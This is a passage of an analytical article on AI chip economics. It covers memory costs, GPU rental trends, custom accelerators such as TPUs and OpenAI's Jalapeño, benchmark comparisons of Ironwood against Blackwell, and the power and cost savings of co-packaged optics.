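The rush for AI chips also raised memory prices. SemiAnalysis reports sharp increases for DRAM, which is used in servers' ordinary memory and in HBM, and for NAND, which is used in flash storage. Temple 8 Capital expected rising HBM prices to make a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 more expensive to replace a year later.

Epoch AI's study of performance per dollar couldn't capture this, because its data end in 2025 and it uses a single price over the whole period for every chip except the H100 and H200. If more expensive memory added $4,000 to the price of a $40,000 chip, a one-year improvement of 49 per cent in performance per dollar would fall to 35 per cent.

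Old chips lose value more slowly when replacement costs and rents rise. When new chips offer 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, the same computing power costs 67 per cent as much to buy after one year and 30 per cent as much after three. If nothing else changed, the rent on an old chip should fall at about that rate. The table compares this expected decline with SemiAnalysis' rents for one-year H100 contracts, using the midpoint of each range.

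| Period | Rent per hour | Share of early-2023 rent | Share expected from the 49% trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | 77% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | 64% | 47% |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | 56% | 36% |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | 79% | 30% |

Rents fell more slowly than the trend from the beginning, partly because they also cover electricity, buildings and staff, which don't get cheaper as quickly. Then, after two years of decline, the shortage pushed rents back up. An H100, now in its fourth year on the market, cost $30,000 in 2023. If it is always in use at $2.40 an hour, it earns $21,000 a year before those expenses. Temple 8 Capital argues that such chips no longer depreciate like ordinary technology, but that holds only while newer ones are hard to get. If customers could rent as many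 B200s as they wanted at April's price, the H100's rent would have to drop by more than half to compete.

Rents didn't rise for every older chip during the shortage. In Sarı's data, the median rent for the middle group, which includes the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while for the oldest group it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Chips released before 2020 have much less memory, so a large model must be split over many more of them, and sending data over the slower links between them takes up much of the time.

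## Custom accelerators compared with GPUs

Instead of buying new GPUs or renting old ones, a company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can design its own and pay a factory to make them. A custom chip can be cheaper than a GPU because it is designed for a narrower job, so it does more work with the same silicon and power. It can also be cheaper because the seller takes a smaller profit. GPU makers can respond by copying the engineering or cutting their prices.

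### What engineers gain by specialising

Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. Google's TPU does this in a "systolic array", a grid of small multipliers wired to their neighbours. In recent TPUs the grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). Each cell holds one weight. As inputs move across the grid from one edge, each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to a running total that moves from cell to cell. The finished totals leave at another edge without going through memory on the way. The grid does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle but takes in only about 256 new inputs, so the chip spends little energy fetching numbers.

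A large grid is efficient only when it is full. If a table is narrower than 256, the software pads it with zeros, and part of the grid is wasted multiplying them. Each attention head in Llama 3 8B works with 128 numbers, which limits the attention calculations to half the grid's full speed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses 64, which limits them to a quarter. GPUs work on smaller blocks and lose very little on either model. Google can design Gemini to fit the TPU's grid, but a customer running another developer's model has to use that model's existing dimensions.

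On-chip memory helps in a similar way, because the chip does not have to fetch numbers stored there from the slower HBM. Halving the number of bits in each number cuts the size of a multiplier circuit to roughly a quarter and halves the bytes that the chip must read for each weight.

A designer can also shape the network for one kind of work. Each chip in Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, connects directly to six neighbours in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Optical switches join blocks of 64 chips into groups of up to 9,216. Nvidia connects 72 chips through electronic switches, so any chip can reach any other in one step.

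None of these techniques is exclusive to custom chips. Nvidia's data centre GPUs have had matrix-multiplying units since 2017, and its Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't do natively. A custom chip's engineering advantage therefore has to be measured for each generation.

### The seller's margin and the cost of a design

Gross margin is the share of a price that remains after the cost of making the product:

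price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A custom chip avoids only part of this markup. Google buys most of its TPUs through Broadcom, an American company that turns customers' designs into finished chips and orders them from a factory. Epoch AI's *Changelog* assumes that Broadcom earns a gross margin of 50 to 65 per cent on TPUs. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75 per cent across its business. At those margins, a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $40,000 from Nvidia and for $20,000 to $28,600 from Broadcom.

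Broadcom's lower margin accounts for a good part of the TPU v6e's apparent lead in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's figures are 5.9 times an H100 for the v6e and 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300, so the TPU leads by a factor of 2.6. The lower margin explains a factor of about 1.7, using the middle of Epoch AI's range, which leaves about 1.5 for everything else. Some of that remainder comes from the v6e's small memory. It has about a sixth of Ironwood's HBM, so it was cheap for its arithmetic speed partly because it lacked memory that decode needs.

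Designing a chip also costs a lot before the first one is made. The company must pay engineers, buy design tools, write software and produce test chips. Whether this pays off depends on the number of GPUs that the custom chips replace:

GPUs replaced at break-even = design cost ÷ (installed cost of one GPU − installed cost of the custom chips that do its work)

Suppose designing a custom chip and its software costs $1 billion, and a GPU costs $40,000. The custom chip costs $8,000 to make, and the design partner charges $16,000 for it, a 50 per cent margin. Either chip needs another $10,000 of servers, networking and buildings. The result depends heavily on how much work the custom chip does compared with the GPU.

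| Work per custom chip (GPU = 1) | Saving per GPU replaced | GPUs replaced at break-even | Custom chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $29,200 | 34,000 | 27,000 |
| 1.0 | $24,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.8 | $17,500 | 57,000 | 71,000 |
| 0.6 | $6,700 | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.5 | −$2,000 | never | never |

A custom chip can save money even when it is much slower than a GPU, but below about half the GPU's speed, the cost of extra servers and floor space cancels the saving.

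Delay is just as dangerous. Industry-wide performance per dollar has been improving by about 49 per cent a year. If the chip in the 0.8 row arrives a year late, a GPU at the same price will by then do 49 per cent more work, and the custom chip will do only 0.54 times as much work as that GPU. It will have to replace about 635,000 GPUs to break even, 11 times as many as if it had arrived on time.

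The GPU seller can also cut its price. At $30,000 per GPU, the chip in the 0.8 row would have to replace 133,000 GPUs. The customer benefits from the discount either way, so a credible custom chip can partly pay for itself by making GPUs cheaper. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that buyers were gaining from TPUs "even before turning one on".

### From the first TPU to TPU 8i

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, only for inference. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared it with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU on six of Google's own programs. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. It used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the K80 had no special hardware. Users also needed answers within milliseconds, which left too little time to fill large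 batches on the GPU. Slow memory limited four of the six programs on the TPU, and the researchers calculated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. GPUs have since gained matrix units and shorter number formats, so the 2017 ratios don't show how the two kinds of chip compare today.

In April 2026 Google announced that it had split its eighth TPU generation into two designs (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*). TPU 8t is for training and keeps the torus, with up to 9,600 chips in a group. TPU 8i is for inference and for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time writing answers.

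| Feature | Ironwood | TPU 8i | What it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB | fewer reads from HBM |
| HBM | 192 GB | 288 GB | more stored context, so larger batches |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 9.6 terabits/s | 19.2 terabits/s | exchanges at each layer |
| Longest route among about 1,000 chips | 16 steps | 7 steps | less waiting for each token |
| Native 4-bit arithmetic | no | yes | fewer bytes per weight, faster arithmetic |

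The shorter routes come from a new network layout called Boardfly. A torus connects chips in rings along each dimension, and the farthest chip in a ring is halfway round, so the longest route in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Boardfly uses switches with many connections, so a message can cross most of the distance in one step. Training mostly sends large amounts of data in regular patterns, which suits a torus, but during decode a mixture-of-experts model sends small messages to different chips at every layer and has to wait for them.

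The benefit of a shorter route depends on how fast users want tokens. Suppose a model has 60 layers with two exchanges in each, and every step along a route takes half a microsecond. A sixteen-step route then adds 0.96 milliseconds to each token, and a seven-step route adds 0.42. The difference is about 5 per cent of the time per token for a user who gets 100 tokens a second, and more than a quarter at 500 tokens a second.

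Vahdat and Lohmeyer also write that the larger on-chip memory lets TPU 8i host "massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". That is hard to reconcile with the size of the cache for long contexts. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens, so the 384 megabytes on one chip would hold roughly 11,000 tokens. All the on-chip memory in a group of 1,152 chips would hold the caches of about a hundred agents with 128,000 tokens each, with no room left for weights. Most of the stored context will still have to be in HBM.

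Google claims that TPU 8i provides 80 per cent more inference per dollar than Ironwood. The announcement doesn't give the model, the number format or the speed per user. If Google ran the new chip at 4 bits and the old one at 8, the change in format could account for much of the gain, and a customer who needs 8-bit numbers would see a smaller gain. The claim also compares TPU 8i only with another Google chip, not with a GPU. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which sells the chip, said in September that TPU 8i matched or surpassed Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

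### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Amazon has the largest custom chip programme after Google's, and outsiders know less about it. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed some volumes. Amazon launched the next version, Trainium3, in December 2025. It uses Trainium chips for training and inference. Like the TPU, they have large grids of multipliers that work best on matrices whose dimensions suit the grids.

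Microsoft introduced Maia 200, an inference chip, in January 2026 and said it gave 30 per cent more performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its data centres. Meta's MTIA began as a chip for ranking posts and advertisements. Shan, Xie and Nanos wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño* in August 2026 that neither programme had got off the ground despite years of work. Meta's programme may be about to grow. Tan expected production shipments of an MTIA chip for inference and recommendations in the quarter ending in early November. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Meta plans to install three gigawatts of MTIA chips by the end of 2028, with deliveries for the first gigawatt starting in the second half of 2027.

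OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only. OpenAI did the core design with help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI published test results in August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). On three open models, the chip's best output per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, and it returned complete answers in 28 to 59 per cent of the time the Nvidia chips took.

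OpenAI divided output by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for a GB300. Those ratings exclude host computers and switches. Shan and colleagues estimate that 128 Jalapeño chips, with their hosts and switches, use about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. In their comparison, which includes all the power a site draws from the grid, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell.

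Blackwell is also an older chip. Nvidia's Rubin, like Jalapeño, uses HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory. Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produce about the same number of tokens per dollar. Nvidia's system used speculative decoding in those tests and OpenAI's did not, so Jalapeño may improve more as its software matures. In CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Tan claims that the chip runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU. That is more favourable to Jalapeño than Shan and colleagues' estimate, at least if the GPU is a Rubin.

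OpenAI supplied all the figures. SemiAnalysis staff watched the test runs in its laboratory but did not run the full set of tests. Nobody had published results for long coding sessions.

The chip is also barely in use. Broadcom counted Jalapeño among its shipments for the quarter to early August, but Shan and colleagues describe the chips OpenAI had as engineering samples and expect most 2027 production to come late in the year. OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Broadcom has a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. At 1,250 watts each, that would be about a million chips, ignoring the power used for cooling, which is far above the break-even volumes in the example.

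### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras and Groq, two American companies, took the idea of on-chip memory much further. Their chips hold the model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory that other chips use for small amounts of working data. Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that factories normally cut into dozens of chips. Groq uses many ordinary-sized chips with no memory other than SRAM. The specifications below come from *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the last two columns are derived from them.

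| Processor | Memory for weights | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once | Processors needed for Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 milliseconds | 7 |
| Groq | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 3 microseconds | about 2,200 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 microseconds | 12 |

These processors can decode very quickly for a single user because reading the weights takes almost no time, but they have little memory. SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM, so a large model must be spread over many processors, and data has to travel between them for every token. The stored context also takes up memory. Even with no weights on it, a Cerebras wafer would hold the context of only about ten Kimi users with 128,000 tokens each, so batches stay small and fewer users share the cost of the hardware.

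Golden and colleagues at Harvard and Meta compared these designs with GPUs, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of SambaNova, another start-up. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and few users, Cerebras needed 23 per cent of the H100's time per token, Groq 30 per cent and SambaNova 49 per cent. For the 70-billion-weight Llama with 128,000 tokens of context, they modelled performance instead of measuring it. Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, but as the batch grew, the H100, AMD's MI300, the TPU and SambaNova became better choices.

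Idle power use differed even more. The GPUs drew about 20 per cent of their rated power when idle, Gaudi 30 per cent, SambaNova 40 per cent and Cerebras 80 per cent. If each system worked at full power half the time and sat idle the other half, a GPU would use 20 per cent more energy per token than if it were always busy. The Cerebras system would use 80 per cent more, so a wafer-sized processor needs steady traffic.

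Software was the biggest obstacle. Getting a Llama model running on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would run. Preparing a model for Groq could take more than 4,500 seconds each time.

The study is less useful for ranking products on sale in late 2026 because its Gaudi chip was the first generation, its TPU dates from 2023, and SambaNova's power was measured on an older model than its speed. The paper also reports that Cerebras uses tens of thousands of times less energy than an H100 to move a byte, but this set of results needs checking because the printed formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them. That may be only a misprint.

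### Specialised chips and custom chips

A chip can be specialised without being custom. Groq and Cerebras designed theirs for any customer that wants fast answers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill that replaces HBM with cheaper, slower memory, since prefill depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Three months later Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder. Nvidia can spread the design cost of an inference chip over many buyers, but the price still includes its margin, so buyers may get the savings from specialisation without the savings from avoiding that margin.

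Chips specialised for one stage of inference can sit idle when traffic changes. Suppose an operator has 50 chips that only do prefill and 50 that only do decode, matching its current traffic. If users then send longer inputs and prefill needs 70 per cent of the chip time, the operator can serve only 50/70, or 71 per cent, of the traffic that 100 interchangeable chips could. OpenAI gave up some efficiency to avoid this problem by having Jalapeño do both stages. Shan and colleagues stress that it is a general inference chip, which ran a Chinese model in addition to OpenAI's own, and also the video game Doom.

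TPUs complicate the definition of a custom accelerator because Google designed them for its own workloads but now also sells them. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs and plans to buy about 400,000 of them outright and rent the rest from Google. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tan identified Anthropic in December 2025 as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order. An Ironwood TPU that Anthropic buys still counts as a custom accelerator here, but Anthropic pays Google a margin on it. As outside sales grow, Epoch AI plans to base its TPU prices on an average across all buyers instead of on Google's costs alone.

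### How InferenceX tests chips

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, runs InferenceX, the public benchmark from which Epoch AI took its 111 test runs. Each test fixes a model, a number format and the length of the input and output, for example 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. It then raises the number of simultaneous requests in steps and records how fast each user receives tokens and how many the chip produces in total. The results form a curve, and a fair comparison of two chips uses the points on their curves where the speed per user is the same. SemiAnalysis also publishes costs per token, based either on its estimate of what the chips cost to own or on rental prices.

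SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the instructions for every test are public, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat one, and that each point on a chart links to the log of the run that produced it. SemiAnalysis lists Google, OpenAI, AMD and Nvidia among its supporters, and chip makers' engineers help tune the software. The results are therefore closer to what a well-supported customer could achieve than to what an ordinary customer gets on the first day.

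The agent version, AgentX, replays coding sessions. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The benchmark replaces the original text with invented text but keeps the lengths, the pauses, the launching of helper agents and the amount of earlier text that each request repeats. It holds a set number of sessions open for at least 15 minutes. A unique marker at the start of each session prevents the system from reusing stored context from a different session, which would inflate the results. In runs with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, half the requests had at least 88,000 tokens of input, and the median output was 413 tokens.

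Such a workload tests the chip and also how well the system sends each request to the machine that holds its context, and moves older context to cheaper memory and back. In August, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek when both ran open-source serving software. A software update on Nvidia's side on 21 August then put the B200 ahead, with no change to either chip.

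### Ironwood against Blackwell

In September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside results for Ironwood on InferenceX. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 8-bit numbers, using the test with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on a B200 and $0.276 on a B300. These figures count input and output tokens together. If the whole cost fell on the output, a million output tokens would cost about $1.63 on Ironwood.

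The article also gives Google's own cost for an Ironwood, $1.03 an hour, and states how much using this figure changes the comparison. The hourly costs behind the other results can be worked out from that change. In the table, the first row, the costs at 20 tokens a second and the output at 100 tokens a second are calculated this way.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ownership per hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
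| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 20 per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 100 per user | 1,860 | 2,170 | 2,280 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

Ironwood's advantage comes almost entirely from its lower cost per hour. Its output per chip is 5 per cent higher than the B200's at the slow setting and about 14 per cent lower at the fast one. Outside buyers pay about 18 cents an hour more than Google does, presumably mostly for Google's margin, but still spend much less than they would on a B200. At the slow setting, Ironwood users waited 5.4 seconds on average for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. When the test instead fixed the time for a complete answer at 20 seconds, Ironwood was only 8 per cent cheaper than the B200,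 and at around 30 seconds the B200 was cheaper.

This comparison assumes that the user owns the chips, at costs that SemiAnalysis estimates for a very large buyer. For a company that rents, the choice depends on rental prices. Based on the output figures in the table, Ironwood is cheaper at 100 tokens a second only if its rent is below 86 per cent of the B200's. With B200s at $6.62 an hour in early December, the limit would be about $5.70. At 20 tokens a second, Ironwood would be cheaper even at a slightly higher rent than the B200's. Rents in a shortage depend on what is available, so the ranking for tenants can change from month to month while the ranking for owners stays the same.

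The 8-bit format also put the B300 at a disadvantage because its faster 4-bit arithmetic went unused. Ibarra and colleagues report that Nvidia's chips keep their lead over Ironwood with 4-bit numbers, although the answers lose some quality. They expect TPU 8i to close the gap because it also has 4-bit arithmetic. A customer whose model works well at 4 bits should wait for a 4-bit comparison with TPU 8i before relying on the September result.

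Neither side used speculative decoding or ran prefill and decode on separate chips, though both techniques are also common. Nvidia's racks of 72 GB300s perform better when the two stages are separated. Against such a rack, Ironwood was competitive for the fastest and the slowest answers, but at speeds in between the GB300 delivered about 30 per cent more performance per dollar, even when Ironwood was priced at Google's internal cost. Google separates the stages for its own models but had not yet finished the software for outsiders. Its new software for running ordinary open models on TPUs was still in a private trial.

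One change to that software, in how Ironwood lays out stored context in memory, had already doubled the number of tokens that fitted in one configuration. With 128 simultaneous requests, total output rose 16.5 per cent and the typical wait for the first token fell 95 per cent, because requests no longer queued for memory space.

The choice of model also affects the result. Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new software, and engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning it. Ibarra and colleagues say that starting with models whose shapes suit the TPU makes sense. The result is good evidence that an outsider can run a large open model on TPUs more cheaply than on comparable 8-bit GPUs, but weak evidence about a model such as gpt-oss, whose attention heads fill only a quarter of the grid. SemiAnalysis was still working on AgentX for TPUs in September.

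### Custom chips' share of supply

According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was about 65 per cent more chips than in the second quarter, and more of them were newer, faster models.

Combining this with Epoch AI's other estimates gives a rough market share for TPUs. The world had 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of them added during that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and rise steadily each quarter, the third quarter would add about 7 to 9 million. TPUs would then make up 22 to 30 per cent of the computing power sold.

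Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, each with about two-thirds of an H100's 8-bit speed, add roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 to 6 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If Amazon had a similar share of new sales, custom chips supplied roughly 30 per cent of the computing power sold in the third quarter. Epoch AI doesn't count Microsoft's, Meta's or OpenAI's chips, but there were still few of these. Custom chips' share is probably lower for models that run at 4 bits, because Blackwell has a larger advantage in that format.

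Broadcom's accounts provide a check on the price of a custom chip. Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking for the quarter to 2 August, more than triple the figure a year earlier. Tan said that custom accelerators made up 73 per cent of it. That is $12.2 billion, or about $15,000 for each of the 800,000 TPUs, close to the $16,000 in the break-even example. The match is approximate because the revenue includes some chips for other customers and the two quarters may not cover the same months.

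Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to double to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and again to $230 billion in 2028. If custom chips keep their share of that revenue and each dollar buys 49 per cent more computing power every year, the computing power of Broadcom's custom chips would triple annually. If the total computing power sold across the market grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-quarter share would rise to about 30 per cent after one year and 36 per cent after two.

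## Optical interconnects: moving data between chips with light

The rest of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from networking equipment, which an AI data centre needs whatever chips it uses. Data mostly travels through copper wire inside a rack and as light through glass fibre between racks. A converter at each end of the fibre links it to the electronic chips. Engineers are now moving these converters from the edge of the machine into the chip's package. This saves power, though less for a whole data centre than some suppliers' figures suggest. The change could matter more inside the scale-up network, where copper's short reach limits how many chips can act as one.

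### Why copper runs out of reach

A wire carries bits as changes in voltage. The faster the voltage changes, the more of the signal the wire and its insulation absorb per centimetre, so faster signals can't travel as far. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, put the limit at about two metres for a single electrical channel, or lane, carrying 200 gigabits a second. That is enough to cross a rack or reach the one beside it.

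Much of copper's progress has come from faster lanes, as with Nvidia's scale-up link, NVLink. Between NVLink's first and fifth versions, the number of lanes per GPU rose only from 32 to 36, but the speed of each lane rose tenfold, from 20 to 200 gigabits a second. A Blackwell GPU, which uses the fifth version, can therefore send 7,200 gigabits a second. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, doubles that by sending data in both directions over the same wires at once.

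Doubling the speed of each lane again, to 448 gigabits a second, will be harder. Today's links use four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits, and the faster lane would need 224 billion pulses a second. Using more levels would reduce the number of pulses, but the levels would be closer together and noise would cause more errors. Patel and colleagues are unsure whether an electrical signal at that speed could travel more than a few centimetres, whereas light in a fibre loses very little power over the length of a building.

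### The path of a bit

When a switch in one rack sends a bit to a switch in another through plug-in optical modules, the switch chip first sends the bit along 15 to 30 centimetres of copper to the front panel, where the module plugs in. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* puts the loss on this kind of path at about 20 decibels, so only about 1 per cent of the signal's power arrives. A digital signal processor in the module restores the timing and shape of the pulses, and a modulator imprints them on a laser beam that enters the fibre. At the far end, a detector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and a second signal processor cleans it up. The bit then crosses more copper to reach the other switch chip.

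Co-packaged optics puts the "optical engine" (the modulator, the detector and their electronics) in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical path shrinks to millimetres and its loss falls to about 4 decibels, so about 40 per cent of the signal's power arrives. The signal no longer needs a processor to repair it, and the chip can use smaller, less powerful driver circuits. The laser usually stays outside the package, in a removable unit that sends steady light to the modulator through a fibre.

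In a module that carries 800 gigabits a second, the signal processor uses six or seven watts, somewhat less than half the module's power. Lambda's *Silicon Photonics for AI Clusters* explains that other electronics that compensate for the long copper path also become unnecessary. The table gives the power needed to carry 800 gigabits a second, including the laser's. Meta's figures come from its tests of Broadcom's Bailly switch, and Patel and colleagues estimated theirs for an Nvidia switch.

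| Source | Plug-in module | Co-packaged optics | Saving | Energy per bit (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 15 W | 5.4 W | 64% | 19 → 7 |
| Patel and colleagues | 16–17 W | 4–5 W | 73% | 21 → 6 |

### The saving for a whole cluster

A switch has a limited number of ports, so large networks stack switches in layers. GPUs connect to the bottom layer, and each higher layer joins the switches below it. If every switch has *k* ports and no layer is a bottleneck, *L* layers can connect at most

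2 × (*k* ÷ 2)^*L*

Two layers of 144-port switches can connect 10,368 GPUs, and three layers can connect about 746,000. With 512-port switches, two layers are enough for 131,072 GPUs.

Patel and colleagues calculate what co-packaged optics would save in a cluster of Nvidia GB300s. They change only the switches in the scale-out network and leave ordinary modules in the separate network that connects the cluster to storage and users. The percentages for each design are relative to a three-layer network of plug-in modules.

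| | Co-packaged optics, three layers | Co-packaged optics, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Power of plug-in modules | −84% | −84% |
| Power of switches | +23% | −21% |
| All networking power | −23% | −48% |
| **Total cluster power** | **−2%** | **−4%** |
| All networking cost | −31% | −46% |
| **Total cluster cost** | **−3%** | **−7%** |

The three-layer network uses about 9 per cent of the cluster's power, so cutting that by 23 per cent saves about 2 per cent of the total. The switches use more power because they now contain the optical engines and lasers.

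About half of the larger power saving comes from removing a layer of switches. This doesn't require light, because the number of layers depends on the number of ports. Nvidia also sells a 144-port switch that takes plug-in modules. Co-packaged switches make flatter networks easier to build because they split their bandwidth among many ports inside the box, but an operator can also split it with external cabling.

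The cost figures are slightly inconsistent. Networking makes up 15 per cent of the cluster's cost, and 46 per cent of that is about 7 per cent of the total, which matches the table. But 31 per cent of the networking cost would be nearly 5 per cent of the total, not 3.

How much a customer saves with co-packaged optics depends on the seller's margin. A 144-port switch needs 72 generic modules, which cost $72,000 at $1,000 each. The optical engines and lasers that replace them cost $35,000 to $40,000 to supply, but with a 60 per cent gross margin the customer would pay about $90,000. Co-packaged optics therefore saves money mainly for customers who now buy Nvidia's more expensive modules, and those who buy generic ones could pay more.

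### Lambda's 3,137 extra GPUs

Lambda, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, gives a much more favourable estimate. It calculates that co-packaged switches in a cluster of 41,472 GPUs would free enough power for another 3,137, or 7.6 per cent more:

1,440 switches × 3.05 kilowatts saved ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per GPU = 3,137 GPUs

The 1.4-kilowatt rating covers only the GPU. An extra GPU also needs power for its share of the server's processors, the switches and other equipment. The 200,000-GPU cluster that Patel and colleagues describe draws 435 megawatts before cooling, or 2.175 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, the power Lambda saves would run about 2,000 more GPUs.

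The 3.05 kilowatts is also more than the optics alone can account for. It equals 21 watts for each of the 144 ports, but a plug-in module uses only 15 to 17. Some of the difference may come from cooling fans, because the new switch is liquid-cooled, or from comparing maximum ratings instead of typical use. If replacing a module saves 12 watts, as Patel and colleagues' figures imply, replacing all 144 saves 1.7 kilowatts per switch.

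| Assumptions for the 41,472-GPU cluster | Extra GPUs | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda's | 3,137 | 7.6% |
| 2.175 kilowatts per extra GPU | about 2,020 | 4.9% |
| The same, with 12 watts saved per port | about 1,140 | 2.8% |

The figure in the last row is close to the 2 per cent that Patel and colleagues find for a three-layer network. Lambda acknowledges that rack layout, cooling and power distribution also affect how many GPUs an operator can add.

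Lambda's headline figure depends partly on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 10,368 GPUs needs only two layers of switches and three switch ports per GPU, but one of 41,472 needs three layers and five ports per GPU. The larger cluster saves more because it has more ports per GPU to replace. For the smaller cluster, Lambda's method gives only 470 extra GPUs, or 4.5 per cent.

Lambda has since installed the switches in a working data centre in Quebec (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Lambda and Nvidia call it the first large-scale deployment to run production AI work. In Lambda's tests, throughput was the same as with plug-in modules. Delays were 3.8 per cent shorter within a rack and 10.1 per cent shorter across a larger group of racks, and the optics ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. A cluster of this size needs only 216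 of the switches, according to 虎嗅网's *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (2026), so the deployment doesn't show whether suppliers can make them in large numbers.

### Larger groups of chips

A Blackwell GPU can send nine times as much data over NVLink as over the scale-out network. Plug-in optical modules could carry the NVLink traffic, but each GPU would need nine at its own end and nine at the switch. These 18 modules would draw about 300 watts, or 14 per cent of the GPU's share of the cluster's power. Co-packaged optics would draw about 80 watts. Switching from copper to light could raise power use, because a short copper cable needs no optical converters, but the group of GPUs linked by NVLink could then extend over many racks.

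Splitting a model's weights across 72 chips instead of eight nearly doubles each chip's capacity to run agents, according to Epoch AI's index. The benefit of using more than 72 chips depends on the model and on how fast users want answers.

The next table compares groups of 72 and 576 chips. Each chip reads eight terabytes a second, and each weight takes up half a byte. In each decode step, the chips read all the weights once and spend the remaining time reading users' stored context. The last column shows how many users each chip in the larger group can serve, relative to a chip in the smaller group.

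| Model | Tokens per second, per user | Time per token | Reading weights, 72 chips | Reading weights, 576 chips | Users per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 50 | 20 ms | 0.9 ms | 0.1 ms | 1.04 times |
| 1 trillion weights | 100 | 10 ms | 0.9 ms | 0.1 ms | 1.08 times |
| 10 trillion weights | 50 | 20 ms | 8.7 ms | 1.1 ms | 1.7 times |
| 10 trillion weights | 100 | 10 ms | 8.7 ms | 1.1 ms | 6.8 times |

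A model the size of Kimi K2.6 gains little from a larger group of chips, because 72 chips already read its weights in under a millisecond. If a model has ten times the weights and its users want 100 tokens a second, the smaller group spends most of each step reading weights and has little time left to read users' context. The table omits the time chips spend on arithmetic and exchanging messages, both of which could reduce the gain from a larger group. Speculative decoding would also reduce it. Optical scale-up links are therefore worth most to companies that run very large models at high speed.

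### Why Nvidia has stayed with copper

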